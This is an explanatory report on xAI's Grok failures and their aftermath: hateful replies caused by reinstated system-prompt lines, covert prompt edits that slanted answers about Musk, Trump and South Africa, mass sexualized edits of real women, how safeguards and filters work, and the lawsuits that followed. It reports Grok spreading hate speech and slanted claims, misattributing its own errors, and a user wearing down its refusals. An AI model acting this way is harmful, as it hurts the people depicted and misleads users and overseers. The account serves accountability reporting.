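That evening, xAI paused Grok's replies. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported that a message on Grok's account said the company was removing the posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". This sounds like an output filter, which checks what a model has produced before anyone sees it, but the message gave no technical details.

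The next day, Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. At the end of the week, xAI apologized and gave a longer explanation, blaming mostly its own system. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, it had changed code that fed into Grok's account on X, and the change brought back a set of instructions the company had retired. These became part of the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before any user's message.

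To find out which instructions had caused the trouble, xAI's engineers ran ablations, removing pieces and checking how the output changed. They settled on three: that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect a post's tone and context in its reply, and that it should answer like a human and keep things engaging.

According to the statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduced, those last two instructions led Grok to put engagement ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. A reply that matched the tone of a hateful thread would be hateful too. This also accounts for Musk's point about manipulation, but it means the manipulation worked because of the company's instructions. Some of the Nazi references also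 came in reply to users who hadn't asked for them.

The timing supports xAI's account. It put the life of the faulty update at 16 hours, which means it ended at about 3 p.m. Pacific, or 6 p.m. on the East Coast. Around then, Grok's account began describing its earlier posts as an error. (It blamed "an earlier model iteration", which doesn't match the company's explanation.)

Another possible cause was a set of lines that xAI had deliberately added to Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it to assume that the media were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism nonprofit, told Czopek that pushing Grok in that direction would bring "a flood of politically incorrect posts". Those lines had been in place for a few days before July 8, so they probably weren't enough on their own, but they may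 have made the retired instructions more dangerous. The company's statement didn't settle whether they did, and only xAI could run the tests that would.

xAI said afterward that it had removed the old code and restructured the whole system. It also published the new system prompt on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

### Two earlier changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users asked Grok to show its reasoning on who spread the most misinformation on X. The text it produced included an instruction to ignore all sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, blamed a colleague who had added the instruction thinking it would help. He said the company reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out and that Musk had no part in it.

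In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. There is no evidence of such a genocide. xAI attributed these replies to an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, which had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without review.

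The failure in July came less than two months after that promise. xAI said that nobody had tampered with the prompt this time and that a change elsewhere in the code had brought back the retired instructions. Either the new review didn't cover such changes, or a reviewer let this one through. Publishing the prompts would not have helped much either if the text on GitHub differed from the text Grok was using.

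### Accident, weak safeguard or decision

The July posts come closest to an accident, because nobody appears to have intended Grok to praise Hitler and xAI says it had meant to retire the instructions responsible. However, the accident was in releasing those instructions. Someone at the company had written the line about not being afraid to offend, presumably on purpose, and the lines xAI added over the July 4 weekend also encouraged Grok to risk offending people.

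Meta's tools made intimate pictures of celebrities because of a weak safeguard. Stone said clearly that company policy prohibited them. Weak safeguards were also mainly responsible for the undressing of people on X, at least for material that xAI's own policy banned.

Staff from several departments at Meta approved written standards that allowed its chatbots to produce a demeaning paragraph about a racial group. Even a better filter would have let such a paragraph through if it had been built to those standards. Meta disputes that the document's passages on children reflected its policy, but it has not disputed that the document was authentic or that it contained those passages. Meta has not said that the exception for race was also contrary to its policy.

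The celebrity characters fall between a weak safeguard and a decision, because Meta chose to permit labeled parodies but failed to make sure they had labels. The employee made their chatbots deliberately, but nothing in Reuters' report shows that anyone more senior approved them.

A written decision is much easier to establish than an accident, because anyone can compare a leaked standard with the public rules, while the evidence for an accident usually comes from the company itself. X's users noticed Grok's public posts within hours. Meta's chats were mostly private, and their problems came to light only through an internal document, weeks of testing by journalists and a state lawsuit.

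Several other cases fit the pattern badly. The February change to Grok was a written instruction, but it is hard to say which rule a user would have broken by doing the same. X forbids using its services to "artificially amplify or suppress information", but that rule is headed "Platform Manipulation and Spam", and users are free not to mention critics of Musk. The "white genocide" replies were false and off topic, but users often post such things on X. The problem in both cases was that the company's own chatbot gave slanted answers and nobody was told.

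A death that Reuters reported in August 2025 is also a poor example of this pattern, although the harm was much worse. According to KSL, a Meta chatbot invited a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive problems to visit it in New York, and he died after a fall on the way. The chatbot was a variant of a persona that Meta had created with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. The danger came from the chatbot's offer of a meeting that could never take place, and rules about what people may post were not written for that.

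Character.AI, a service on which people talk with fictional characters, is an even less similar case. Its chatbots are the product itself, while Grok and Meta AI are additions to networks where people mainly post for one another. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024, alleging that he had become emotionally dependent on one of the chatbots. Dawn reported that the parties have since agreed in principle to settle that case and others in four states, on undisclosed terms. The case also differs because Garcia's central complaint was about dependence, which a user can develop even if the chatbot never produces a sentence that a platform would remove.

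## Why do a company's rules fail to stop its own AI?

A ban on what users may post doesn't affect a chatbot until someone builds it into the software that makes and publishes the chatbot's output. It can be built in at several points, and the stranger's bikini request from the opening example passes through all of them.

### Before the picture exists

When the stranger's request arrives, the company already has the photograph, the instruction and the names of both accounts. As the host, X can decide who may make such requests and which pictures they may submit. In January it limited image generation to subscribers, but that limit doesn't restrict what subscribers can request. X could also have let people edit only pictures from their own accounts. That would have protected the woman's post, but software can't tell whether an uploaded photo shows the person who uploaded it.

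The developer normally checks the request next. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which documents the safeguards on a rival image generator, describes a language model that reads each request and can refuse it before it reaches the generator. A monitor then examines the words and the uploaded photograph together. The combination matters because neither is suspicious alone. People routinely upload ordinary photographs, and a request for a bikini is harmless if the subject is a cartoon character.

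Even a good check can't show whether the woman in a picture has agreed to the edit. A company can avoid that problem by refusing to sexualize any real person, but then it also turns away people who want such edits of themselves.

In its published instructions, xAI told Grok to assume good intent and that there were "no restrictions" on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes, according to Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”*. That permission covered fiction, so it didn't authorize editing images of real women. But a system that assumes good intent is less likely to refuse a doubtful request.

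If the request passes, the model makes the picture. *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* (2026), a class action complaint on behalf of three plaintiffs from Tennessee, describes the usual method, called diffusion. The model starts with visual static and refines it step by step, and the user controls none of the steps. (xAI's own announcement of its Aurora image model, which the complaint quotes, calls that model "autoregressive", meaning that it builds a picture piece by piece.)

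At this stage, the developer can control the model through training, by removing sexual images from the training data and teaching the model to refuse certain requests. Bloomberg's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports another class action, in which the plaintiff alleges that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, did not remove such images from its training data, and that Grok could not have made the deepfakes if it had. The second claim is probably too strong. OpenAI filters its training data but still relies heavily on blocking requests and finished pictures, and a model trained on ordinary beach photographs can put swimwear on anybody.

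An output filter then examines the finished picture. OpenAI tested all its safeguards together on requests it had designed to produce forbidden images. For sexual content, the safeguards blocked 89.1% of the requests to one version of the generator. Another 10.4% resulted in a safe picture and 0.52% in a forbidden one, compared with 2.07% forbidden for the previous generator. OpenAI reports that this difference is not statistically significant. The percentages would fit a set of 193 requests, in which case 0.52% is a single picture.

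Either of Musk's companies could have run an output filter, xAI before handing over the picture or X before posting it. But a filter that receives only the finished picture would have trouble with the typical Grok edit, because a woman in a bikini looks much the same whether she put it on herself or Grok added it. To tell the difference, the filter also needs the request and the source photograph.

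### After the picture exists

The next step is publication. *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), a consumer protection complaint, alleges that Grok could produce up to four images in about three to five seconds. Instead of posting them at once, X could have sent them privately to the requester or waited for the woman's approval. Private delivery would have kept the images out of her replies but would not have stopped anyone from making them.

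X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted, according to unnamed people at X and xAI cited in Gold's CNN article, *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*. If they are right, the people responsible for enforcing X's rules on users had little or no say over what the company's own AI posted.

X's recommendation system then affects how many other people see the post. X could leave Grok's edits of real people out of recommendations, but the picture would remain in the woman's thread and on Grok's profile, where anyone could browse the account's pictures in one place. Screenshots from early January showed the profile filled with sexualized images, according to a Guardian report that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

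A user report is the first chance for anyone outside the company to intervene, but it depends on someone seeing the picture, recognizing what is wrong with it and taking the trouble to complain. On January 2, Grok's account directed users to file reports with the FBI and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse for reports of child abuse. Those reports might help an investigation, but neither organization runs X or can fix Grok.

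Finally, a human moderator may review the post and remove it. Moderators work for the host and must judge consent and age from much the same limited evidence as a filter. They may also have to pass the case on, because US companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the national center.

The plaintiffs in a lawsuit that Michigan Public (2026) covered allege that Grok's maker failed to do this adequately. According to their complaint, a Wyoming woman's stepfather used Grok to generate about 7,000 sexually explicit files. If he kept them to himself, nobody else could have reported them. The company could still have noticed one account generating thousands of them, provided it kept and checked its records.

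### Tools built for uploads

Platforms developed their moderation for material that people bring from elsewhere. The clearest example is hash matching, which computes a digital fingerprint of an image and compares it with those of images that investigators or companies have already catalogued. Hive's *CSAM Detection*, the documentation for a commercial service, describes a system that also returns a "match distance", a measure of how much two images differ, which helps it find altered copies of a known image. But an image that Grok has just generated is not in any catalogue, so the software has no copy to match it against.

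In *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp*, the plaintiffs list hash matching among the industry's standard ways to block "similar, newly generated content". But Hive describes hash matching as a way to detect known material, with a separate classifier for new material. Hash matching can still stop someone from submitting a known abuse image to a generator for editing, and it can find later copies of a generated picture once that picture is in the catalogue.

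*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, cites an unnamed person who said X's filters were poorly equipped for AI-generated nudity. X usually found child abuse images by matching them against a database, so an edited image wouldn't automatically set off the warning.

The alternative is a classifier, a model that estimates from an image's contents whether it belongs to a forbidden category. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes using both hash matching and a classifier from Thorn, a child safety nonprofit. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse material and argues that suppliers have little incentive to publish rigorous tests of them. The data needed for such tests is illegal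 to possess.

It is unclear what tools xAI used. One of Gold's sources questioned whether the company still used outside tools from Thorn and Hive. Thorn said it no longer worked directly with X, and Hive did not respond. Most of the January pictures showed adults, so a child abuse classifier would not have caught them anyway.

Account penalties are even less suited to a company's own AI. Suspension deters people who want to keep their accounts and can choose to behave differently, but it does not change how Grok behaves. The company can switch off Grok's account, as it did with the text replies in July 2025, but that means withdrawing a product, which managers have commercial reasons to avoid.

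X can suspend the people who make the requests, but there were many of them. In Bouchaud's sample, about 8,500 users accounted for 20,000 images, so suspending one user beforehand would have prevented only two or three images on average.

Human review would slow image generation. Grok averaged more than 20,000 images an hour during the nine-day surge, based on The New York Times' count. If a reviewer needed ten seconds for each, checking them all would take about 57 people working without a pause, or nearly 240 people on 40-hour weeks. A company of X's size could hire that many, but users would have to wait for a picture that Grok could make in seconds, and the reviewers still wouldn't know who had consented.

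### Who was responsible inside the companies

Much of the evidence about xAI's internal arrangements comes from unnamed people. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained several documents and interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of whom asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. Musk, X and xAI did not answer the reporters' detailed questions.

xAI had bought X in March 2025, so the two companies had belonged together for about nine months when the editing button appeared. Even so, two people said that X's safety teams found it hard to work out which team at xAI to contact. Two people also said that those teams had repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. Public warnings existed too. Users had complained that Grok was answering requests to undress real women, and one post on X in June 2025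 drew more than 27 million views.

The two rule books also conflicted. X allows consensual pornography, as Gold points out, but xAI's policy prohibited pornographic depictions of people's likenesses. A filter that applied X's general standard on nudity would have let through pictures that xAI banned. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, said in Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* that a company that draws no hard line ends up with "more gray areas". Rivals that prohibit all sexual edits of real people have an easier filter to build.

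The best-known detail about staffing is that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, attributes this to internal documents, but Siddiqui and colleagues cite two people as their source. The number may not be relevant to bikini edits, because the team's task was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, and nothing in the report shows that it was responsible for preventing those edits.

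Other safety work rested with a few senior leaders. In early December, three of them announced that they were leaving, and Gold identifies them as the heads of product safety, reasoning safety and model behavior. Their announcements were public, so the departures, unlike the reasons for them, don't depend on anonymous sources. The Information reported in November 2025 that X had laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety. X added its editing button shortly after both companies had lost people who might have objected to it or limited it.

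xAI did employ many people who looked at Grok's output. Hundreds of "AI tutors" labeled it to improve the model. The company had originally told people on several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to make it, according to three people, and two said that this had changed by summer 2025. One person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to undress someone from the spring of 2025 onward, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

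That is only one worker's impression. If it is roughly right, people at xAI were seeing the problem more than six months before the scandal, but their job was to train Grok, not to enforce rules against it.

### Permissiveness as a selling point

There is stronger documentary evidence of what xAI wanted Grok to be. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained a waiver in which xAI asked staff to accept work with "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content", and two former employees confirmed receiving it. The waiver alone proves little, because people who build filters also have to look at disturbing material. The instructions for Ani, a flirtatious companion character, are harder to explain that way. They told the chatbot to expect the user's "undivided adoration" and to be sexually explicit, and the reporters verified them in source code from Grok's website.

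xAI also advertised its looser limits. Musk wrote in August 2025 that "spicy mode" had helped new technologies such as VHS succeed. Fortune (2026) carried an Associated Press report that Musk pitched Grok as an edgier alternative to rivals with more safeguards. A group of state attorneys general wrote to xAI that the ability to make non-consensual intimate images "appears to be a feature, not a bug", as the office of the Illinois Attorney General announced. Virginia's attorney general used nearly the same phrase in the November lawsuit, adding that the companies had "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to win users, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Both are accusations, and no court has tested them.

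Unnamed sources describe pressure from Musk in the same direction. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that he championed a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to the chatbot. One of Gold's sources said Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring", and that at a meeting shortly before the scandal he was "really unhappy" about restrictions on the image generator. After the scandal, a former employee told The Verge that Musk was "actively" trying to make Grok "more unhinged" (summarized in Ha, 2026, *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?*).

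These people's accounts suggest that an employee who proposed a stricter filter would have been arguing against Musk, the chief executive, and against the metric he used to judge the product. None of them claims that Musk ordered anyone to allow the undressing of strangers.

During the scandal, average daily downloads of the Grok app rose 72% between January 1 and 19 compared with the same period in December, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Some new users may have come out of curiosity or for Grok's other features, so the figure doesn't show how many wanted to use it to undress someone. But demand for the app did not immediately fall when the company broke its own rules.

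### Launching first

A study of the risks before launch might have caught the problem. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to consider misuse "from the earliest possible stage", mentions image editing, and warns against adding safeguards after a product has become complex. The plaintiffs in *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* say it is standard in the industry to have outside experts try to defeat a product's safeguards before release, a practice called red-teaming.

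No public document shows a study of this kind for X's editing button, and X never mentioned Grok in its three annual risk reports to the EU. xAI may have run private tests. If it did, either the tests missed requests that thousands of users thought of within days, or the company launched despite the results. On January 1, about a week after the tool opened to everyone, a user complained that it worked on pictures of children. An xAI employee thanked the user and replied that the team was "looking into further tightening" the guardrails.

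### Determined users or missing safeguards?

Musk gave a different explanation in January. He said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" may sometimes cause something unexpected, and that the company then fixes the bug immediately. xAI took a related position to court in July, when it sued a South Carolina man it accuses of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this was the company's first lawsuit against a user.

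Musk is right that no filter is perfect, and stricter ones have drawbacks. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a company can build guardrails that check images for children, but these guardrails slow the system down, require more computing and sometimes reject harmless requests.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) shows the trade-off between blocking unsafe images and refusing harmless requests in an earlier image generator. In automated tests, checks on requests and finished pictures left 3.1% of results unsafe and wrongly refused 10.1% of harmless requests. When the chatbot could also refuse requests, unsafe results fell to 2.5%, but wrongful refusals rose to 17%. A product manager could reasonably hesitate to accept that trade-off. Rivals have also had public failures. Researchers found videos of what appeared to be sexualized minors on OpenAI's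 Sora app, even though the *Sora 2 System Card* describes scanning prompts, video frames and comments.

But imperfect filters can't explain the volume on X. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexual images of women in nine days. OpenAI's previous generator let through about 2% of the difficult sexual requests in the company's test. A filter with that miss rate would have let through about 36,000 of Grok's images, which would still have been a scandal. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI tested against its own policy, using requests it selected.

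AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests worked on X, so most users did not need to be persistent. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that Grok's images in the same period also included illegal Nazi and Islamic State material. The weak limits on sexual edits were apparently part of a wider lack of limits on images.

The Reuters test in January is the most direct comparison with rivals, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every time. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carried the results, quotes ChatGPT's reply to one request, that editing someone's image without consent violates "ethical and privacy guidelines". The test was easy because the reporters had told the chatbots that the people pictured did not agree, so it doesn't show that rivals would refuse a more devious user. Even if the reporters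 tried all 98 requests on each rival, refusing every one is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

Grok could refuse for the right reason, but it rarely did. In one explicit refusal, it replied that it would not produce images of a person's body "without their explicit consent".

X's own actions are further evidence against blaming users alone. The share of pictures showing people in minimal attire fell steeply on Grok's public account after the company restricted it. This shows that X could prevent most of the bad images, though not that it could have stopped every one in December. The restriction also meant that fewer people were able to ask for them.

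Yet X applied its worldwide block only to that account. Outside that account, it promised to block pictures of real people in revealing clothing only in places where they were illegal. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make such pictures in the Grok app.

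## Who is punished, the user or the company?

On January 3, 2026, Musk posted that users who made illegal content with Grok would suffer "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", as quoted in Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*.

There is a good case for this rule. In the bikini example, the stranger picked the woman, decided what to do to her picture and probably knew she hadn't agreed. Ordering a new abusive image is also at least as bad as finding an old one and uploading it, so it would be odd to punish it less. Mike Masnick, who wrote Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, has long argued that users, rather than platforms, should be liable for what users do, though he is scathing about how Musk's companies have behaved.

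The weak point is the comparison with uploading. A person who uploads a picture already has it, while the stranger who tags Grok has only a photograph of a clothed woman and a typed request. Treating the request as an upload makes the company look like an ordinary host, when it helped make and publish the altered picture. The company can also prevent far more harm than any single user can, because one change to Grok's settings affects every request.

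xAI has since described Grok in court as a "neutral tool, subject to user control", Tech Brew reported. But the same court filing says that Grok refused a user's requests because they broke its content rules. A pencil is a neutral tool, and it refuses nothing. xAI decides what Grok will turn down, so the company has part of the control.

More than one party can be responsible for the same harm, so blaming the user doesn't require excusing the company. Musk's post mentioned consequences only for users, though it did not say that the company was blameless.

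### Suspensions, reports and arrests

xAI put numbers on its enforcement in July 2026, in a complaint against one of its users. It said that so far that year it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, resulting in at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports. The ratio may improve, because investigations take time, and several reports can concern the same person.

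As Stanciuc pointed out, these are xAI's own figures, disclosed in a case it chose to bring. The passage Techdirt quotes from the complaint doesn't explain what the suspended users had done. It also doesn't separate reports about images Grok made from reports about photographs people uploaded or requests Grok refused, so 73,604 is not a count of abuse images made by Grok. In January, Musk had written that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors from Grok. The reports don't disprove this, but they suggest that attempts to make such images were common.

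Many of the reports may have been of little use to the police. According to Harrison Dupré, the national center has said that xAI almost always leaves out key information, making more than 90% of its reports useless. If that share applied to the 2026 figure, about 7,400 reports would have been usable.

In the Wyoming case, a stepfather allegedly made some 7,000 files with Grok. The victim's lawsuit alleges that xAI sent the center only the original photograph. When police asked for the generated images and for the internet address that could have helped identify the stepfather, xAI allegedly didn't respond. If that is true, xAI delayed the punishment of the kind of user it says should be punished.

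The national center deals with children, so its reports don't cover the adult women who were the main targets in January. xAI gave no separate figure for users it had penalized for digitally undressing adults.

### What happened to the feature and its managers

Grok's account faced no comparable penalty. It stayed active after posting millions of sexualized images, though X restricted which images Grok could make and who could request them.

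Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Apple privately threatened in January to remove it from the App Store, Stanciuc reported. Removal would have stopped new iPhone downloads and directly hurt the company's business, which suspending a user doesn't do.

Neither X nor xAI has publicly announced disciplining any manager over the images. Three senior safety leaders announced their departures in early December 2025, before the surge, so their exits were not a punishment for it.

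Virginia and Oregon sued the company in November, seeking civil penalties, court orders against the alleged practices and the return of illegal profits, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). The claim for profits follows from Virginia's allegation that the company weakened Grok's safeguards to attract users. If a court agreed, returning the profits would remove some of the reward for weakening the safeguards. The company could also face lawsuits from victims and fines from regulators.

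### xAI's lawsuit against Terry Harwood

On July 14, 2026, xAI sued Terry Wayne Harwood, a 67-year-old man from South Carolina, in a federal court in Texas. Maruf reports in *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* that police had arrested him and three other men earlier that year on multiple counts of alleged sexual exploitation of a minor. The criminal case is separate from xAI's lawsuit, and Harwood had not publicly responded to the lawsuit when Stanciuc wrote about it.

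xAI alleges that Harwood used false identities to open accounts and uploaded non-sexual photographs of numerous adults and minors. Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* reported that he allegedly did this through two accounts between December 8, 2025, and February 18, 2026, and asked Grok for sexual pictures and videos of the people in the photographs. The company says that Grok refused and that Harwood kept trying until he got around its safeguards.

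This account puts the responsibility on Harwood. As Stanciuc observed, xAI argues only that a determined user defeated Grok's attempts to refuse, not that Grok can't produce such material. The timing is awkward for xAI because the alleged misuse lasted about ten weeks, five of them after X announced its block on January 14. That block, however, applied only to Grok's public account on X, and Harwood allegedly used accounts with xAI.

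The complaint lists four things that xAI's terms prohibit: violating a person's privacy or right to publicity, undressing real people, depicting people's likenesses pornographically, and sexualizing or exploiting children. The January 2025 policy did not explicitly ban undressing people, so whether that ban applied to Harwood depends on when xAI added it. xAI may not need the ban, because the January 2025 policy already covered the two breaches that the complaint spells out, which concern privacy and publicity rights and the sexualization of children.

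xAI wants unspecified damages and an order permanently banning Harwood from its platform. The company can close his accounts without a judge's help, but a man who uses false names can open new ones. A court order would add the threat of punishment for contempt if he returned. xAI also wants him to pay the costs of any claims that his alleged victims bring against the company.

The case went to Judge Reed O'Connor, whom Masnick calls Musk's "favorite judge". No ruling on xAI's claims had been reported by early December 2026.

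### How the indemnity clause moves the cost

In xAI's terms, the user agrees to "indemnify, defend, and hold harmless" the company against claims connected with their use of the service, including the company's legal fees.

Suppose a woman sues xAI because a user altered her photograph, and a court awards her $200,000. xAI pays the award and another $100,000 in legal fees. Under the clause, it can demand the full $300,000 from the user. If the user has only $20,000, xAI recovers at most that much and bears at least $280,000 of the cost. The woman keeps her full award either way, because the clause only determines how xAI and the user divide the cost.

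Most individuals could not pay such a bill. A person in prison earns very little, and home insurance generally excludes deliberate wrongdoing. One user may also have many victims. Even when a user has money, xAI must identify them and win a second case. That might be worthwhile against someone who made thousands of images, but probably not against the typical user in Bouchaud's sample, who had requested two or three.

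The clause also covers much more than crime. One part applies to any claim related to a user's "access to or use of the Services", even if the user broke no rule. Read literally, it could make a user pay when an innocent request produced a harmful result. Masnick made a similar point about the lawsuit as a whole, noting that xAI's arguments about its terms don't seem limited to illegal conduct.

Courts might not enforce the clause that broadly. If Texas law governs the contract, a company can pass on the cost of its own negligence only if the contract says so expressly and conspicuously. xAI calls the clause "clear and conspicuous" in its complaint, but the wording it quotes doesn't mention the company's own negligence, which a victim suing xAI over weak safeguards is likely to allege.

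xAI may have nothing to recover from Harwood yet. Masnick found no indication that any of his alleged victims had sued the company. For now, the claim is more useful to xAI as a warning to users and as a public statement about who is to blame.

### Victims and the company's terms

The people in Harwood's photographs never agreed to his contract with xAI, so it doesn't bind them. They can sue him, the company or both. In Britain, MP Jess Asato has sued over fake images of her, and the company denies liability, according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026).

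A victim who uses Grok or X may have her own contract with the company, though. In January 2026, the influencer Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York, saying Grok had created non-consensual images of her. xAI sued her in Texas, saying she had breached its terms by suing in New York. She replied in April that this was "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*. Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports that xAI was still arguing in August that its lawsuit should continue.

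Harwood was the first user xAI sued over what Grok produced, but the company had taken a user to court before. It had already used its terms against a woman who says she is a victim. The clause at issue in her case only concerns where she can sue, but suing in a distant court can be expensive.

### Did users agree to the terms?

All of this depends on whether the user accepted the terms. A Grok user brought a proposed class action over privacy, and xAI tried to move it to Texas under a clause in the terms. In August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give "reasonably conspicuous notice" of those terms. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reported that xAI could not move the case.

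In a second ruling, on October 22, Judge Noël Wise refused to send Devin Rose's dispute with xAI to arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case. Rose had created a free Grok account in March 2025 and later bought a $30 subscription, which he says renewed without clear warning. xAI argued that he had agreed to arbitration, but Wise found the notice on the sign-up page too inconspicuous, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026). Wise did not decide whether Rose's complaints about the subscription were justified.

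The indemnity clause is also in xAI's terms, though neither ruling was about it. A user who never accepted those terms did not promise to cover the company's losses. Harwood could make this argument if he signed up through similar screens.

He might still lose, because one trial judge's decision doesn't bind another and xAI may have changed its screens before he opened his accounts. In another case, xAI argued that three judges in the same district had enforced X's clause sending disputes to Texas, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had not produced screenshots of the sign-up screens or shown which screen each plaintiff had seen. One plaintiff had opened an account in March 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to future changes. Eric Goldman, a law professor, told KQED that courts are "inconsistent" about updated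 terms and that the outcome often depends on the design of the screens.

In September, a California judge refused to pause women's proposed class action over Grok deepfakes or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

Even if users are not bound by the terms, xAI can still report them to the authorities, and criminal law applies to them. The company would mainly lose its contractual right to make them cover its costs.

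### The French criminal investigation

The most serious action against the company's leaders is a criminal investigation in Paris. It began in January 2025 and originally concerned X's algorithm and the suspected fraudulent extraction of data. On January 2, 2026, two members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Éric Bothorel, contacted prosecutors about Grok's sexual deepfakes, and the prosecutors added the matter to the existing case. The offense carries up to two years in prison and a fine of €60,000, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*.

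Police searched X's Paris offices on February 3, with Europol, the EU's police agency, present. According to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026), the case also grew to include suspected complicity in possessing and distributing child sexual abuse images, as well as the denial of crimes against humanity. Prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on April 20 as the people who ran the platform at the time of the suspected offenses, but neither came.

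Yaccarino left X in July 2025, about five months before the surge in Grok's images, so any case against her over those images would be harder to make. The investigation also covers earlier conduct.

By alleging complicity, prosecutors can pursue a company or executive for helping while still treating the person who made or shared an image as the main offender. But under French law an accomplice must have helped knowingly. Evidence of what managers knew would therefore matter a great deal, including the repeated warnings about sexual images that X's safety teams reportedly gave them.

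On May 7, the prosecutor's office announced that it had opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. It asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies (X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings Corp) under formal investigation. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) explained that the judges could summon them for this step and, if they failed to appear, issue a warrant with the same legal effect. Formal investigation is not a conviction, and judges can later drop the case or send it to trial.

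Musk denied the original accusations in July 2025 and called the investigation "politically motivated". X also called the proceedings political after the search of its offices.

In a book due out on September 2, Johanna Brousse, head of the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, repeated the call to place Musk under formal investigation, Noude reported. By early December, there was no public report that the judges had done so.

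## Does removal on request work when the platform's own AI makes the images?

The threat of punishment does little for a woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself on X and wants it removed. In the United States, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, and it requires platforms to remove such images when the people in them ask. The criminal part took effect on May 19, 2025, but platforms had another year to set up a removal process. X therefore had no duty under the Act to remove anything in January 2026, when Grok was posting large numbers of such images on the site.

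### What the Act makes a crime

The offense applies to "any person" who uses an online service to "knowingly publish" an intimate image of an identifiable individual. It covers real photographs and "digital forgeries", which are intimate images made or altered with software, including AI, that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones.

If a forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that she did not consent to its publication, that she had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting, and that it is not a matter of public concern. They must also prove that publishing it harmed her or that the publisher intended harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. If a forgery shows a minor, they must instead prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum sentence is three years.

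Making an image and keeping it private is not a crime under the Act, though it may break state law. A man who generates a nude picture of a colleague and threatens to publish it to frighten or extort her faces up to 18 months in prison.

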